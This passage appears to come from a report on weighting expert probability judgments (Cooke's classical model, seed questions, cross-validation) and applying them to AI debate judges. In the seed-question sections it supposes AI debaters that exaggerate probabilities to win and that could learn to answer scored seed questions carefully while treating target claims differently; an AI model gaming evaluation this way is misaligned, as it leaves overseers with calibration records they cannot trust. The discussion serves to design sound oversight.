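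In health care, a reference protocol developed at the University of York for Britain's Medical Research Council also recommends mathematical pooling over group consensus. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare it with SHELF, the classical model, IDEA and a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing summaries of the group's. They don't choose a best protocol, and are more concerned that many studies fail to report their methods. In a review they cite of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, 23 used expert opinion in some form, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method.

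### The impartial observer and the debate judge

The judge in an AI debate resembles RIO in that both listen to people who know more about the subject, weigh their arguments, and end with a probability. Kovařík and Carey's model assumes a judge who updates correctly on all the evidence, which is roughly what "rational" and "impartial" require.

In SHELF, though, the experts say what RIO, the rational impartial observer, would believe. O'Hagan thinks they are best placed to know which arguments deserve more weight, and he is probably right as long as they are trying to answer the question. The facilitator asks them to cooperate, and the police officer loses nothing by admitting that Belfast was a small scheme. But debaters are rewarded for winning. If the facilitator asked them for RIO's probability, the one arguing for the limit would say 80 percent and its opponent would say 30. The judge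 therefore has to estimate RIO's probability, despite knowing less than either debater.

Some of SHELF's safeguards don't depend on goodwill. Before the debate, both debaters could submit evidence to a common dossier and agree on the definition of every term. Each could give the analyst its probability privately before hearing the other's. The judge could write down a probability before seeing either number and another at the end, so that readers could see how much the arguments had changed the judge's estimate.

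## Do performance weights beat equal weights?

A judge who has two debaters' probabilities and no reason to prefer either can average them. Scoring debaters on seed questions takes far more work, so it is worth doing only if it gives clearly better answers. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from panels of human experts, and Cooke or his collaborators produced most of that evidence.

Cooke and Goossens compared the two methods in 2008 on 45 panels, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes. They scored each pool by the product of its calibration and information scores. The performance-weighted pool beat both the equally weighted pool and the panel's best expert in 27 panels. In another 15 it was identical to the best expert, because one expert had all the weight. The best expert scored highest in two panels, and the equally weighted pool scored highest in one, on ammonia.

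The gains were often large. In the median panel, which dealt with the Montserrat volcano, the product of the published calibration and information scores was about 2.9 times as high for the performance-weighted pool as for the equally weighted pool. As is typical, most of the gain came from narrower distributions. Performance weights raised the calibration score only from 0.53 to 0.66, but they more than doubled the information score, from 0.82 to 1.91.

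### Clemen's objection

In the same comment that questioned Cooke's scoring rule, Clemen objected that this comparison tests the weights on the same seeds used to set them. This makes the method look better than it is, because experts who scored well by luck get more weight. Suppose ten traffic engineers are all perfectly calibrated and each answers ten seeds. Their calibration scores will average about 0.44, but there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will score 0.68 or more by luck. The classical model may then give that engineer most of the weight, and the pool will look excellent on those ten seeds. On the next ten, the lucky engineer's expected score is 0.44 again. Choosing the cut-off on the same seeds further exaggerates the method's performance.

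Cooke and Goossens accepted that forecasting methods always do better on the data used to set them up. In one of their 45 studies, the analysts later obtained new data. The Dutch property panel had forecast rents for the investment firm's own buildings, and the actual figures were collected a year later. On all 31 rents with known answers, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.82 and the equally weighted pool 0.005. Sixteen of the 31 were the seeds, and on those alone the scores were 0.33 and 0.06, so the gap widened when the 15 new rents were added. On the seeds, however, the medians of the equally weighted pool were slightly closer to the truth.

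The answers to target questions rarely become known, so analysts use cross-validation instead. They set the weights on some of the seed questions and test how well the resulting pool predicts the answers to the rest. They repeat this with different splits and average the results.

Clemen compared performance weights with equal weights on 14 studies, holding back one seed at a time, and performance weights won in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would still win at least nine of 14 about a fifth of the time, so this proved little either way. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better, then to 40 and found no significant difference. Their figures differ from those of the standard software, and nobody has explained all the discrepancies.

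Cooke replied that holding back one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, two experts forecast the tosses of a coin. One always gives heads 80 percent and the other always gives it 20 percent, and the analyst weights each expert by the probability he gave the actual results. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, so the pool gives heads 50 percent. If the analyst holds back one tail, the remaining record is five heads and four tails. The first expert's weight rises to 80 percent, and the pool gives the held-back tail only 32 percent. In the same way, a held-back head gets only 32 percent. Over all ten tosses, these forecasts give the results a probability nearly 90 times lower than the original pool does.

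The complaint is fair, because a real target question has no such link to the seeds. Holding back several seeds at once should weaken the effect, though probably not remove it. When Cooke split the seeds of 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other, performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

### Holding back a fifth of the seeds

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, ran this kind of test on 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. Scored on their own seeds, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study, and the product of calibration and information was on average 3.36 times as high. (The averages of such ratios are geometric means, so that a doubling in one study and a halving in another cancel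 out.)

For the main test, Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80 percent of the seeds and scored the pools on the rest. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to hold back two. The analyst scores both pools on each held-back pair, then averages each pool's products over all 45 pairs. Colson and Cooke's index is the average for performance weights divided by the average for equal weights, so a value above 1 means that performance weights scored higher.

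Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, that many wins would happen about once in a thousand times. But the average gain fell from a factor of 3.36 to 1.44, which suggests that Clemen was right that the earlier comparison overstated the advantage of performance weights. Part of the fall must come from the small test sets, which make it hard to tell good calibration from bad. Results also varied widely between studies, with an index of 7.5 for a panel on mistakes by flight crews and only 0.44 for one on surgical procedures.

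The choice of split matters as well.

| Share of seeds used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weights won | Average gain | Chance of that many wins by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 19 of 33 | 1.25 times | 24 percent |
| 40 percent | 20 of 33 | 1.26 times | 15 percent |
| 60 percent | 24 of 33 | 1.31 times | 0.7 percent |
| 80 percent | 26 of 33 | 1.44 times | 0.1 percent |
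| 90 percent | 25 of 33 | 1.53 times | 0.2 percent |

Colson and Cooke prefer to set weights on 80 percent of the seeds, because weights set on fewer seeds vary more and do not resemble the weights a real study would use. The reason is sensible, but performance weights also won most often at the 70 and 80 percent splits. An older index that averages over every split gives 23 wins and a 1.32-fold gain, a result that chance alone would produce only about 2 percent of the time.

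The 33 studies may not be fully independent either. Six of them were about grants for enrolling children in health insurance, and performance weights won all six. Counting those six as a single win still leaves 21 wins in 28, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 0.6 percent of the time.

### What the index rewards

A high index may not mean a better forecast. On the held-out seed questions, the performance-weighted pools were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. At the 80 percent split, their calibration scores were about three-quarters as high, while their information scores were about twice as high. So performance weights scored higher on the index because they gave narrower distributions, though these were somewhat less reliable.

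With only two test questions, the calibration score also can't penalize overconfidence much. Suppose one pool's 90 percent ranges contain 90 percent of the answers, while another's contain only 60 percent. Their expected calibration scores are 0.56 and 0.33. If the second pool is also twice as informative, it gets the higher overall score, which is calibration times informativeness. A council that wants to know how bad the bus delays could get should probably prefer the first pool.

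O'Hagan's objection that seed questions are not target questions applies to every split of the seeds. Cooke and his co-authors also count a 2018 working paper by Robert Winkler and others, *Averaging Probability Forecasts*, among the critiques of performance weighting, and they complain that people who ignore performance rarely have to defend that choice with data.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, added 16 newer studies. With a fifth of the seed questions held back, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and the average gain was a factor of 1.63. The gain was about 2.0 where one expert had all the weight and 1.4 elsewhere, so the method seems to depend on finding at least one very good expert. Colson and Cooke had found the same pattern, with a gain of 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above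 0.05 and 1.14 when it was below.

In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-back seeds was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. With two held-back seeds, a pool whose 90 percent ranges contain the true answer three times in four would score roughly 0.43 on average. This comparison is rough because some studies held back more than two seeds, and a pool can also lose points if its estimates are consistently too high or too low.

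Cooke and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the particular pool that a study ends up using. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets, for example, had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts got some weight in at least one of those splits, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the weight to all of it.

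### Is some experts' skill real?

Performance weights can help only if some experts are more skilled than others, so that a good score reflects more than luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this without holding back any seeds. For each panel, they randomly reassigned the answers to each seed among imaginary experts. An imaginary expert might get Adams's answer for one city and Clark's for the next, and so had no consistent skill. The team repeated this 1,000 times per panel and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones.

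If apparent differences in skill were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some people are consistently better at giving probabilities, at least within a single session, but it doesn't show how much weight they should get.

Nane and Cooke used the same 49 studies, with 6,761 forecasts from 526 experts. Their results suggest why even a good expert can help only to a limited extent. In the ice sheet study, differences between the seeds explained 55 percent of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between the experts explained less than 2 percent. On two of the 16 seeds, the truth fell on average at about the 94th percentile, so nearly the whole panel had guessed too low, and no choice of weights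 could have fixed that. The 23 studies with at least ten experts and ten seeds show the same general pattern.

Their main purpose was to try a different score. The continuous ranked probability score measures the gap between a forecast's cumulative distribution and the true answer, but it has units, so scores in minutes can't be added to scores in percent. Nane and Cooke solved this by scoring the percentile at which the truth fell. If the truth falls at *v*, where 0.5 is the expert's median, the score is

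1/12 + (*v* − 1/2)²

and lower is better. The analyst adds these up over the seeds and calculates how likely a calibrated expert would be to get such a total. Pools weighted this way compete with the classical model's, both in calibration and in percentage error. The benefit of weighting therefore doesn't seem to depend on Cooke's exact formula. This is a contest between two kinds of performance weights, though, and does not bear directly on equal ones.

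The new score is more lenient towards consistent bias. If the true answers all fall at an engineer's 40th percentile, she is guessing too high, but she gets the same total as an engineer whose true answers are split evenly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Cooke's calibration score would penalize the first engineer.

### Are the best guesses closer to the truth?

A council may care more about a single best guess than about distributions. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing such a guess against the simplest method, a plain average of the experts' medians.

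| Best guess | Improvement over the plain average of medians | Size of error, with the plain average as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 58 percent | 63 |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 43 percent | 70 |
| Median of the equally weighted pool | 29 percent | 78 |

The third column is calculated from their figures. Their "43 percent" means that the plain average's typical error was 1.43 times the weighted average's, so weighting reduced the error by about 30 percent.

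The 43 percent figure comes from averaging medians, and the 29 percent figure from averaging whole distributions and then taking the median, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of performance weights. The like-for-like comparison is 58 percent with 29 percent, which means an error about 18 percent smaller. This gain is useful but much less dramatic than the ratios of combined scores. The median of the performance-weighted pool beat the plain average of medians in 37 of the 49 studies.

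Cooke and colleagues do not mention holding back any seeds for this comparison, so Clemen's objection probably applies. It may apply less strongly here, because the classical model doesn't reward experts for medians close to the truth. Nane and Cooke found that an expert's calibration was only weakly related to the size of their percentage error (rank correlation −0.25).

### Ecologists and the Great Barrier Reef

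The studies so far mostly used panels set up for Cooke's model. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, applied it to forecasts that volunteers made by email under the IDEA protocol. Fifty-eight people in eight groups answered 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a given reef would find. Later monitoring supplied the answers. Only 23 of the 58 had a calibration score above 0.05.

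The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights. With the best cut-off, it rose to 0.50 with global weights and 0.60 with item weights. These gains of 22 and 46 percent are much smaller than those in most of Cooke and Goossens's panels, and they came entirely from higher information scores. All three pools had a median calibration score of 0.36, and their 90 percent ranges contained about 85 percent of the true answers. In some groups, the best guess from an optimized pool was less accurate than that of the group's middle-ranked member.

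These scores may still be too favourable because they come from the same 13 questions that set the weights. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help, but that nobody can guarantee an improvement in advance. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the gain is worth the effort of finding and scoring seed questions.

Averaging experts' quantiles instead of their distributions did far worse, with a combined score of 0.14. Cooke and colleagues explain why with an example in which one expert gives a 90 percent range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, a range that is just as narrow but that both experts consider almost impossible. For ranges, the kind of average can therefore matter more than the weights.

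### Language models as the experts

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried performance weights on language models. Each model gave a probability for every option on multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, drawn from MMLU, which has four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. In each subject, a random 20 percent of the questions served as seeds and the rest as targets, and the researchers averaged the results over five random splits. Because the targets have known answers, they could test the weights directly on questions not used to set them.

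They call their method "Cooke weighting", but it doesn't use Cooke's formula. For each model and subject, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer on each seed, and averages these into a score *S*. The model's weight is then

*w* = exp(*τS*) / (the sum of exp(*τS*) over all the models)

a formula known as a softmax. The parameter *τ* sets how strongly the weights favour the best models. At 0 all weights are equal, and the main tests use 1. There is no chi-squared test, no information score and no cut-off. With *τ* at 1, a model's weight is simply proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers.

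These weights are much more even than Cooke's. Going by the models' overall scores on MMLU-Pro, the best of seven would get about 24 percent of the weight and the worst about 8 percent, whereas Cooke's formula often gives one expert nearly all of it. The experiment therefore tests whether performance weights help in general, but it cannot show whether Cooke's version would do better or worse.

The first panel had three strong models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4. Weighting made little difference on MMLU, where it got 94.04 percent of answers right, against 93.86 for equal averaging and 94.19 for a majority vote. It helped more on MMLU-Pro, where it got 88.03 percent right, against 86.02 for equal averaging and 87.77 for Claude alone.

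The second panel added four models of varying quality: Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.5 35b, DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-OSS-20b. Its results on MMLU-Pro were as follows.

| Method | Correct | Brier score | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-score weights, set for each subject | 87.78 percent | 0.231 | 1.82 percent | 0.173 |
| Log-score weights, one per model | 86.99 percent | 0.246 | 1.79 percent | 0.178 |
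| Weights by share of seeds correct, set for each subject | 85.30 percent | 0.264 | 1.82 percent | 0.170 |
| Majority vote | 84.22 percent | 0.259 | 4.97 percent | 0.074 |
| Equal averaging | 83.81 percent | 0.277 | 1.76 percent | 0.163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 87.97 percent | 0.231 | 3.29 percent | 0.144 |

The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all options, so it isn't comparable with a Brier score for yes-or-no claims. A confident error is a wrong answer that a method gave a probability above 70 percent. The calibration error is the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy, and lower is better.

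Weighting beat equal averaging by about four percentage points, which removed about a quarter of the wrong answers, but it did no better than Claude alone. On this panel, performance weights mainly undid the loss in accuracy caused by including weaker models in the average. On MMLU, however, the weighted pool scored 94.27 percent, against 93.62 percent for the best single model.

The better argument for the pool is that it made only slightly more than half as many confident errors as Claude, but equal averaging made just as few. Weighting did not improve calibration either, and majority voting was by far the best calibrated. Averaging spreads probability over several options, so the pool was probably right more often than its probabilities implied. That is safer than overconfidence, but anyone who used those probabilities without adjustment would be misled.

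### Faulty models and small numbers of seeds

Zheng and Zhang then added unreliable artificial experts. Some gave random probabilities, some were confidently wrong, and some always picked the same option. As more of these were added, majority voting got much worse and equal averaging declined steadily, while the weighted pools held up best. Weights set for each subject were only slightly better than a single weight per model, because these experts were unreliable in every subject.

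The results changed when the models' faults depended on the subject. One test combined three real models with five artificial ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On the economics questions, the panel got 67.41 percent right with equal weights, 84.74 percent with a single weight per model, and 88.89 percent with weights set for each subject.

In another test, the five artificial experts were specialists, accurate in biology, business or economics and unreliable elsewhere. Weighting them separately for each subject gave an overall accuracy of 94.17 percent, compared with 92.62 percent for equal weights. A single weight per expert did worse than equal weights, at 89.39 percent. An expert's strength in one subject can be missed in its overall record, which is a reason to score a debater's claims about road deaths separately from its claims about bus delays.

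Some of these totals are higher than the three real models achieved alone, probably because the researchers built the artificial experts to be accurate in some subjects. The totals therefore aren't evidence of how accurate real panels can be. The artificial experts also had the same faults on the seeds as on the targets. An expert that behaved well only on the seeds would have kept its weight.

Scoring models separately by subject requires enough seeds in each subject. With five seeds per subject on the seven-model panel, subject weights got 85.85 percent right, compared with 86.52 percent for a single weight per model. With 50 seeds per subject, subject weights got 87.42 percent right and single weights got 86.78 percent. An analyst with only a few seeds on each topic may do better to combine them into one score per model.

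Unlike debaters, the models in this experiment each answered alone, gave only probabilities, and gained nothing by persuading anyone. Debaters on opposite sides are likely to err in opposite directions, so an equal-weight average cancels some of the error. Suppose the right probability for the 30 km/h claim is 55 percent and each debater exaggerates by 25 points in its own favour. They would give 80 and 30 percent, which average to 55. If the debater arguing for the limit had received nine-tenths of the weight for its answers to the seed questions, the weighted average would be 75 percent.

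## Seed questions for AI debaters

A debater's weight depends entirely on its answers to the seed questions. Analysts who run human panels have learned a good deal about choosing these questions, but language models raise problems that human experts do not.

### What makes a good seed

Colson and Cooke rule out almanac questions, such as the population of Venice. An expert either remembers the figure or doesn't, so her answer shows little about how she judges uncertain things in her own field. Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to require the same kind of reasoning as the target questions. To forecast casualties under a new speed limit, an engineer has to combine estimates of how much drivers will slow down, how much less harm slower cars do, and how traffic will change regardless of the limit. A good seed question requires her to combine the same factors for another city.

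Hanea and Nane rank seeds by their subject and by whether the answer is available yet. Their ratings appear below with invented examples.

| | Figure not out yet | Figure exists, but the experts don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the target | Most desirable: casualties in a city that lowered its limit last year and reports next month | Reasonably desirable: casualties in a council's unpublished audit of an older limit |
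| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable: next month's count of injuries near new speed cameras | Last resort: an unpublished count for an older camera scheme |

"Not out yet" means that the figure is unpublished, though the event it measures may be long past. In one of their examples, experts answer questions in November 2019 about unvaccinated children in Europe from 2015 to 2018, and the only source is a World Health Organization report due that December.

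Sometimes no seed question exists on the subject itself. For a parasite that was new to one species of oyster, analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. Even then, seed questions should have the same format as the questions being assessed. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities.

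People's patience limits the number of seeds. Cooke's 1991 book recommended 8 to 10, and the 1999 guide by Cooke and Goossens gives 10 to 30 as typical. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, in a workshop of at least a day with no more than 35 target questions. They base this on experience, not on studies of fatigue. Fifteen isn't many, since in simulations by Calleo even 30 independent seeds exposed only 65 percent of the experts whose ranges were about two-thirds as wide as they should have been.

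### Does a good record carry over?

Holding back some of the seeds cannot show whether skill carries over to the targets, and most of the evidence on that is indirect.

Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment in which teachers at a technical college and their students answered technical and general-knowledge questions. The teachers were better calibrated and more informative than the students on the technical questions, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge. An analyst who used general-knowledge questions as seeds would have missed the expertise they wanted to find.

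Calibration can also vary with how far ahead the forecast is. For six years, Dutch weather forecasters gave probabilities for rain, visibility and wind over the next 30 hours. They were much better calibrated for the first 12 hours than for the rest. A debater that does well on figures due next month may do worse on road deaths over two years, and seed questions about the near future would not reveal this.

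In a study of Dutch project managers, younger managers gave better probabilities for project proposals than older ones. But the younger managers also handled more projects within the Netherlands, which were easier to predict. Two assessors' records are therefore comparable only if both answered the same seed questions, or equally hard ones.

Calleo questions the held-back tests. If all the seeds share a cause, the held-back seeds share it with the seeds that set the weights, so a debater who happened to be right about that cause will do well on the test. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split.

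In one of Calleo's simulations, eight experts, some calibrated and some not, answered 20 seed questions, and their pooled answers were then scored on 40 new questions. Without an optimized cut-off, performance weights reduced the error by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. With the optimized cut-off, which puts nearly all the weight on one or two experts, the gain was small or absent. These results assume that experts are as skilled on new questions as on the seeds, which is in doubt for real experts.

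### One surprise, counted many times

Calleo measured how far Cooke's calibration score goes wrong when the seed questions are not independent. In each simulated panel, six experts gave ranges that were sound for each seed taken alone, but the seeds shared causes. The seeds lay at random points on a square map, and the closer two seeds were, the more strongly their outcomes were correlated. Seeds a tenth of the map's width apart had a correlation of about 0.3 in the moderate setting and about 0.6 in the strong setting. If the score worked correctly, about 5 percent of these experts would have scored below 0.05.

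| Seeds | Independent | Moderate dependence | Strong dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 percent | 5.6 percent | 14.3 percent |
| 30 | 5.2 percent | 12.8 percent | 39.1 percent |
| 100 | 6.1 percent | 29.0 percent | 68.4 percent |

The problem gets worse as the analyst adds seeds, because each new one repeats the same surprise and the test counts it as independent evidence. In the worst case, 100 seeds held about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the test rejected more than two-thirds of the well-calibrated experts.

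Calleo calls the ratio between the two numbers the design effect. A design effect of 2 means that 20 seeds are worth ten. If every pair among *N* seeds has the same correlation *ρ*, the general formula reduces for Cooke's four bins to approximately

design effect = 1 + (*N* − 1) × (0.271*ρ* + 0.214*ρ*² + 0.150*ρ*³)

with further terms that hardly matter when *ρ* is 0.5 or less.

### Thirty traffic questions from one year

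Suppose an engineer forecasts next year's change in road casualties in 30 cities, and her range for each city is sound. A quarter of the variance in each forecast comes from factors that affect all the cities at once, such as the price of petrol, so *ρ* is 0.25. Petrol then turns out to be unexpectedly cheap, people drive more, and the shared part of the change in casualties is one standard deviation higher than she expected. Her four bins, from lowest to highest, would typically contain 0, 8, 19 and 3 of the true answers. Her calibration score would then be 0.03, below the usual 5 percent threshold. Shared surprises at least that large, in either direction, happen about one year in three.

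By the formula, her design effect is 3.4, so the 30 questions give about as much information as nine independent ones. This estimate depends heavily on the correlation, which is a guess.

| Share of uncertainty common to all 30 cities | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.9 | 16 |
| 25 percent | 3.4 | 9 |
| 50 percent | 7.1 | 4 |

Calleo's simplest correction replaces the actual number of seeds in Cooke's formula with the equivalent number. This raises the engineer's score from 0.03 to about 0.46. Excalibur, the standard software for Cooke's model, already has a setting for this, called calibration power. Cooke and Goossens discouraged analysts from using it to steer results. Calleo derived the first principled way to choose its value.

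The correction also changes how much weight two debaters get. Suppose one debater has the engineer's counts and the other has 1, 9, 18 and 2, which are hardly different. Without the correction, their scores are 0.03 and 0.33, and if they are equally informative, the second gets 91 percent of the weight. With it, the scores are 0.46 and 0.80, and the second gets 63 percent. The second debater still scores higher, but most of the gap in weight came from counting one petrol price 30 times.

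Dependence also does more harm to the scores of people who know less. An engineer who follows the oil market would have foreseen part of the change, so the shared surprise would affect her answers less. In one of Calleo's strongly dependent settings, about a quarter of the calibrated experts with no special information scored below 0.05. The correction reduced that share to about 9 percent.

An analyst could avoid much of this by spreading the questions across groups with unrelated causes. Six questions from each of five such groups would be equivalent to about 21 independent seeds, even if the correlation within each group were still 0.25. For human experts, the groups could be different years. For an AI debater, old figures may be useless because they have long been public, so the groups would have to be different subjects or distant countries. This conflicts with the advice to keep seed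 questions close to the target.

The analyst also has to estimate the size of the correlation. One year's outcomes aren't enough to tell whether all the cities had an unexpectedly bad year or the engineer overestimates the effect of speed limits, because either would put most of the true answers above her medians. Calleo's remedy is to use outside evidence, such as past records of the same quantities. This works well for traffic because many cities have decades of casualty figures, from which an analyst can estimate how strongly casualties in different cities rise and fall together.

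### How much it matters in published studies

Calleo examined three real panels whose seed questions covered similar quantities in several regions and periods. In a study of political violence, for example, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different part of the world.

| Panel | Seeds | Equivalent independent seeds | Range under other assumptions |
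|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The correction did not fix the panels' poor calibration. Before the correction, all 15 experts scored on political violence had calibration scores below 0.001, and after it only one came near 0.05. In the oil study, the best expert's score rose from 0.011 to 0.107 and stayed above 0.05 under every assumption that Calleo tried. One terrorism expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 under the main assumptions but only to 0.017 under another set.

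Most published studies don't record enough about their seeds to estimate the dependence among them. Calleo therefore recalculated 45 of these studies, which had a median of ten seeds, under assumed design effects. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5 percent of the weight in 29 percent of the studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44 percent.

In the simulations, forecasts based on the corrected scores were about as good as those based on the original scores, or slightly worse, because the experts whom the original score penalized too heavily were mostly poor ones anyway. The correction matters more when someone interprets the score itself, for instance to decide whether a debater is calibrated well enough to take part.

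### Answers the debater may already have

A human expert might look up the answer to a seed question, so Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator with each expert while they work, over a video link if necessary, when the answers already exist. The briefing papers should also leave out the answers, and specialists who help write the seed questions can't sit on the panel.

A language model may be able to reproduce the answer to a seed question if the figure was in its training data. The analyst therefore needs figures that nobody had published when training ended, or events that happened later. If the debater can search the web, the figure must still be unpublished when the debater answers. An official release date can mislead, because a local newspaper may have printed the provisional count months earlier.

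A rough check for leaked answers is to score the debater separately on figures published before and after its training ended. If its 90 percent ranges contain 95 of 100 older figures but only 70 of 100 newer ones, it had probably seen many of the older answers. But if the newer figures all describe the same year, one unexpected event that affected many of them could account for part of the drop.

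Good evidence on the forecasts themselves is harder to find than these rules suggest. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could serve as an expert, since its training covers much of the scientific literature. They had models give distributions for the daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 cities, then estimated how many real observations a simple statistical model would need to predict as well as the language model. This is a sensible test of stored knowledge, which was their subject, but the comparison data were historical weather records, so a model's success would show little about forecasting.

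Selby and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that language models tend to underestimate uncertainty, though the models it studied are now several generations old. Zheng and Zhang measured the calibration of newer models, but they used public exam questions that may have been in the training data. Neither result shows how well calibrated a current model is about next year's bus delays. An average over many models and subjects would not show this for a particular debater either, so the city would have to measure it with its own seed questions.

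### Seeds that don't look like seeds

Hanea and Nane suggest that analysts may put seeds and targets in one list in random order, because people concentrate less towards the end of a long session and the targets should not all come last. They add that experts will recognize some seeds whose answers already exist but may not notice seeds about figures still to come.

Mixing seed questions with target questions matters even though an AI debater does not get tired. If careful answers on the seeds earn weight and persuasive answers on the targets win debates, training on both could produce a debater that treats the two differently, even if nobody intended it. Its score would then describe its answers to the seeds accurately but give no information about its claims to the council.

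Random order won't hide the seeds if they look different from the targets. A debater can easily tell a seed about a count due next month from a target that runs for two years and on which it must defend a side. The analyst can write both from the same template and give some seeds long deadlines. The debaters could also argue some seeds in front of the judge, as they would argue a target. Some targets eventually resolve too. The city will know its number of road deaths two years after the limit takes effect, and the analyst can then check whether the debater did as well on that claim as its performance on the seeds suggested.

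### Whose record is it?

An AI debater's calibration record should apply only to a particular combination of model, prompt and side to argue, because changing any of the three may change its answers. Selby and colleagues prompted their models to play a single expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, with and without a mention of SHELF. A calibration score measured under one of those prompts should not be used for another until somebody has tested whether it still holds. When a developer updates the model, the record should start over, as it would if one human expert replaced another.

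The side a debater argues causes the most trouble. In the scheme that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater trains against a copy of itself. If the two debaters in the speed-limit case are copies of one model, they share the model's score. Performance weighting then gives each debater a weight of one half, so their estimates of 80 and 30 percent pool to 55 percent, whether the model's calibration score is 0.9 or 0.001. The judge can still use the score to decide how far to trust this model's numbers in general, but not to decide which side is right.

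The analyst could instead keep a separate record for each side. But if debaters arguing for new traffic measures had the better record in 40 earlier debates, that may only mean that most of those measures worked. This would be useful evidence about traffic measures, but it wouldn't show that the next debater on that side is more skilful.

Copies of a model also share the errors it learned in training. If both debaters agree that the buses will lose less than three minutes, the judge has heard roughly one opinion, as with the two reactor experts who relied on the same simulation of the leaking pump seal.

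The analyst can ask a model the same seed question in three separate sessions, assigning it to argue in favour, to argue against and to take no side. This test wouldn't work on human experts because they would remember their earlier answers, but a model that keeps no memory between sessions doesn't. Any consistent difference between the answers comes from the assigned role, including any exaggeration meant to win the debate.

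### What cheap seeds can buy

Suppose the analyst wants 50 seed questions on each of three subjects (road deaths, bus delays and shop revenue), with each question answered from both sides and in three wordings. That makes 900 answers. A person answering 50 a day would need 18 working days and would probably give up. A language model could finish in a day at little cost, so the analyst could score it separately on each subject.

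The 900 answers would still rest on only 150 outcomes. Rewording the questions can show that a debater is inconsistent, but it adds no information about the world. The spread of repeated answers also does not replace a stated range. Selby and colleagues cite work showing that repeated sampling from a language model does not produce reasonable distributions of random numbers. In their own tests they set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to make the answers vary less, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

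Fresh outcomes for seed questions are scarce, and the easiest ones to collect are also the most likely to deviate from expectations together. A government may release casualty counts for hundreds of cities on one morning, but they all describe the same year. With a correlation of 0.25 between cities, 30 such seeds provide as much information as nine independent ones, 100 as much as 11, and 3,000 as much as 12.

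With thousands of truly independent seeds, a debater can get a low calibration score for an error too small to matter to a council. Imagine a debater whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth 88 percent of the time, with misses split evenly between the two ends. At those proportions, the debater would score about 0.99 on 30 seeds but 0.006 on 3,000, about the same as Baker, the invented engineer whose ranges missed eight times out of 20. An analyst with thousands of seeds should therefore report, alongside the score, how often the ranges contained the truth.

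Seed questions also have to be replaced for each new model, because once a city publishes its count, the figure can enter the next model's training data.

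## Scoring yes-or-no claims from debaters who are rewarded for winning

Most of a debater's factual claims are either true or false, like the claim that the city will have 16 or fewer road deaths in two years. Cooke's quantile scores do not fit such claims, because the debater gives a single probability and no range. Analysts instead use the Brier score, the logarithmic score, and a version of Cooke's calibration score that groups claims by their stated probability. A debater that is also rewarded for winning has a reason to accept a worse score if that makes the judge more likely to pick it.

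Suppose a debater gave a probability of 0.9 to each of 20 claims, and 14 of them came true.

### Three scores for one record

The Brier score of a claim is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A claim given a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false. The scores of the 14 true claims add up to 0.14 and those of the six false ones to 4.86, so the mean is 5/20, or 0.25. Saying 0.5 every time, which takes no knowledge of the claims, would also have scored 0.25, and saying 0.7 every time would have scored 0.21.

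If a debater gives the same probability *q* to a group of claims and a share *s* of them come true, the mean Brier score is

(*q* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)

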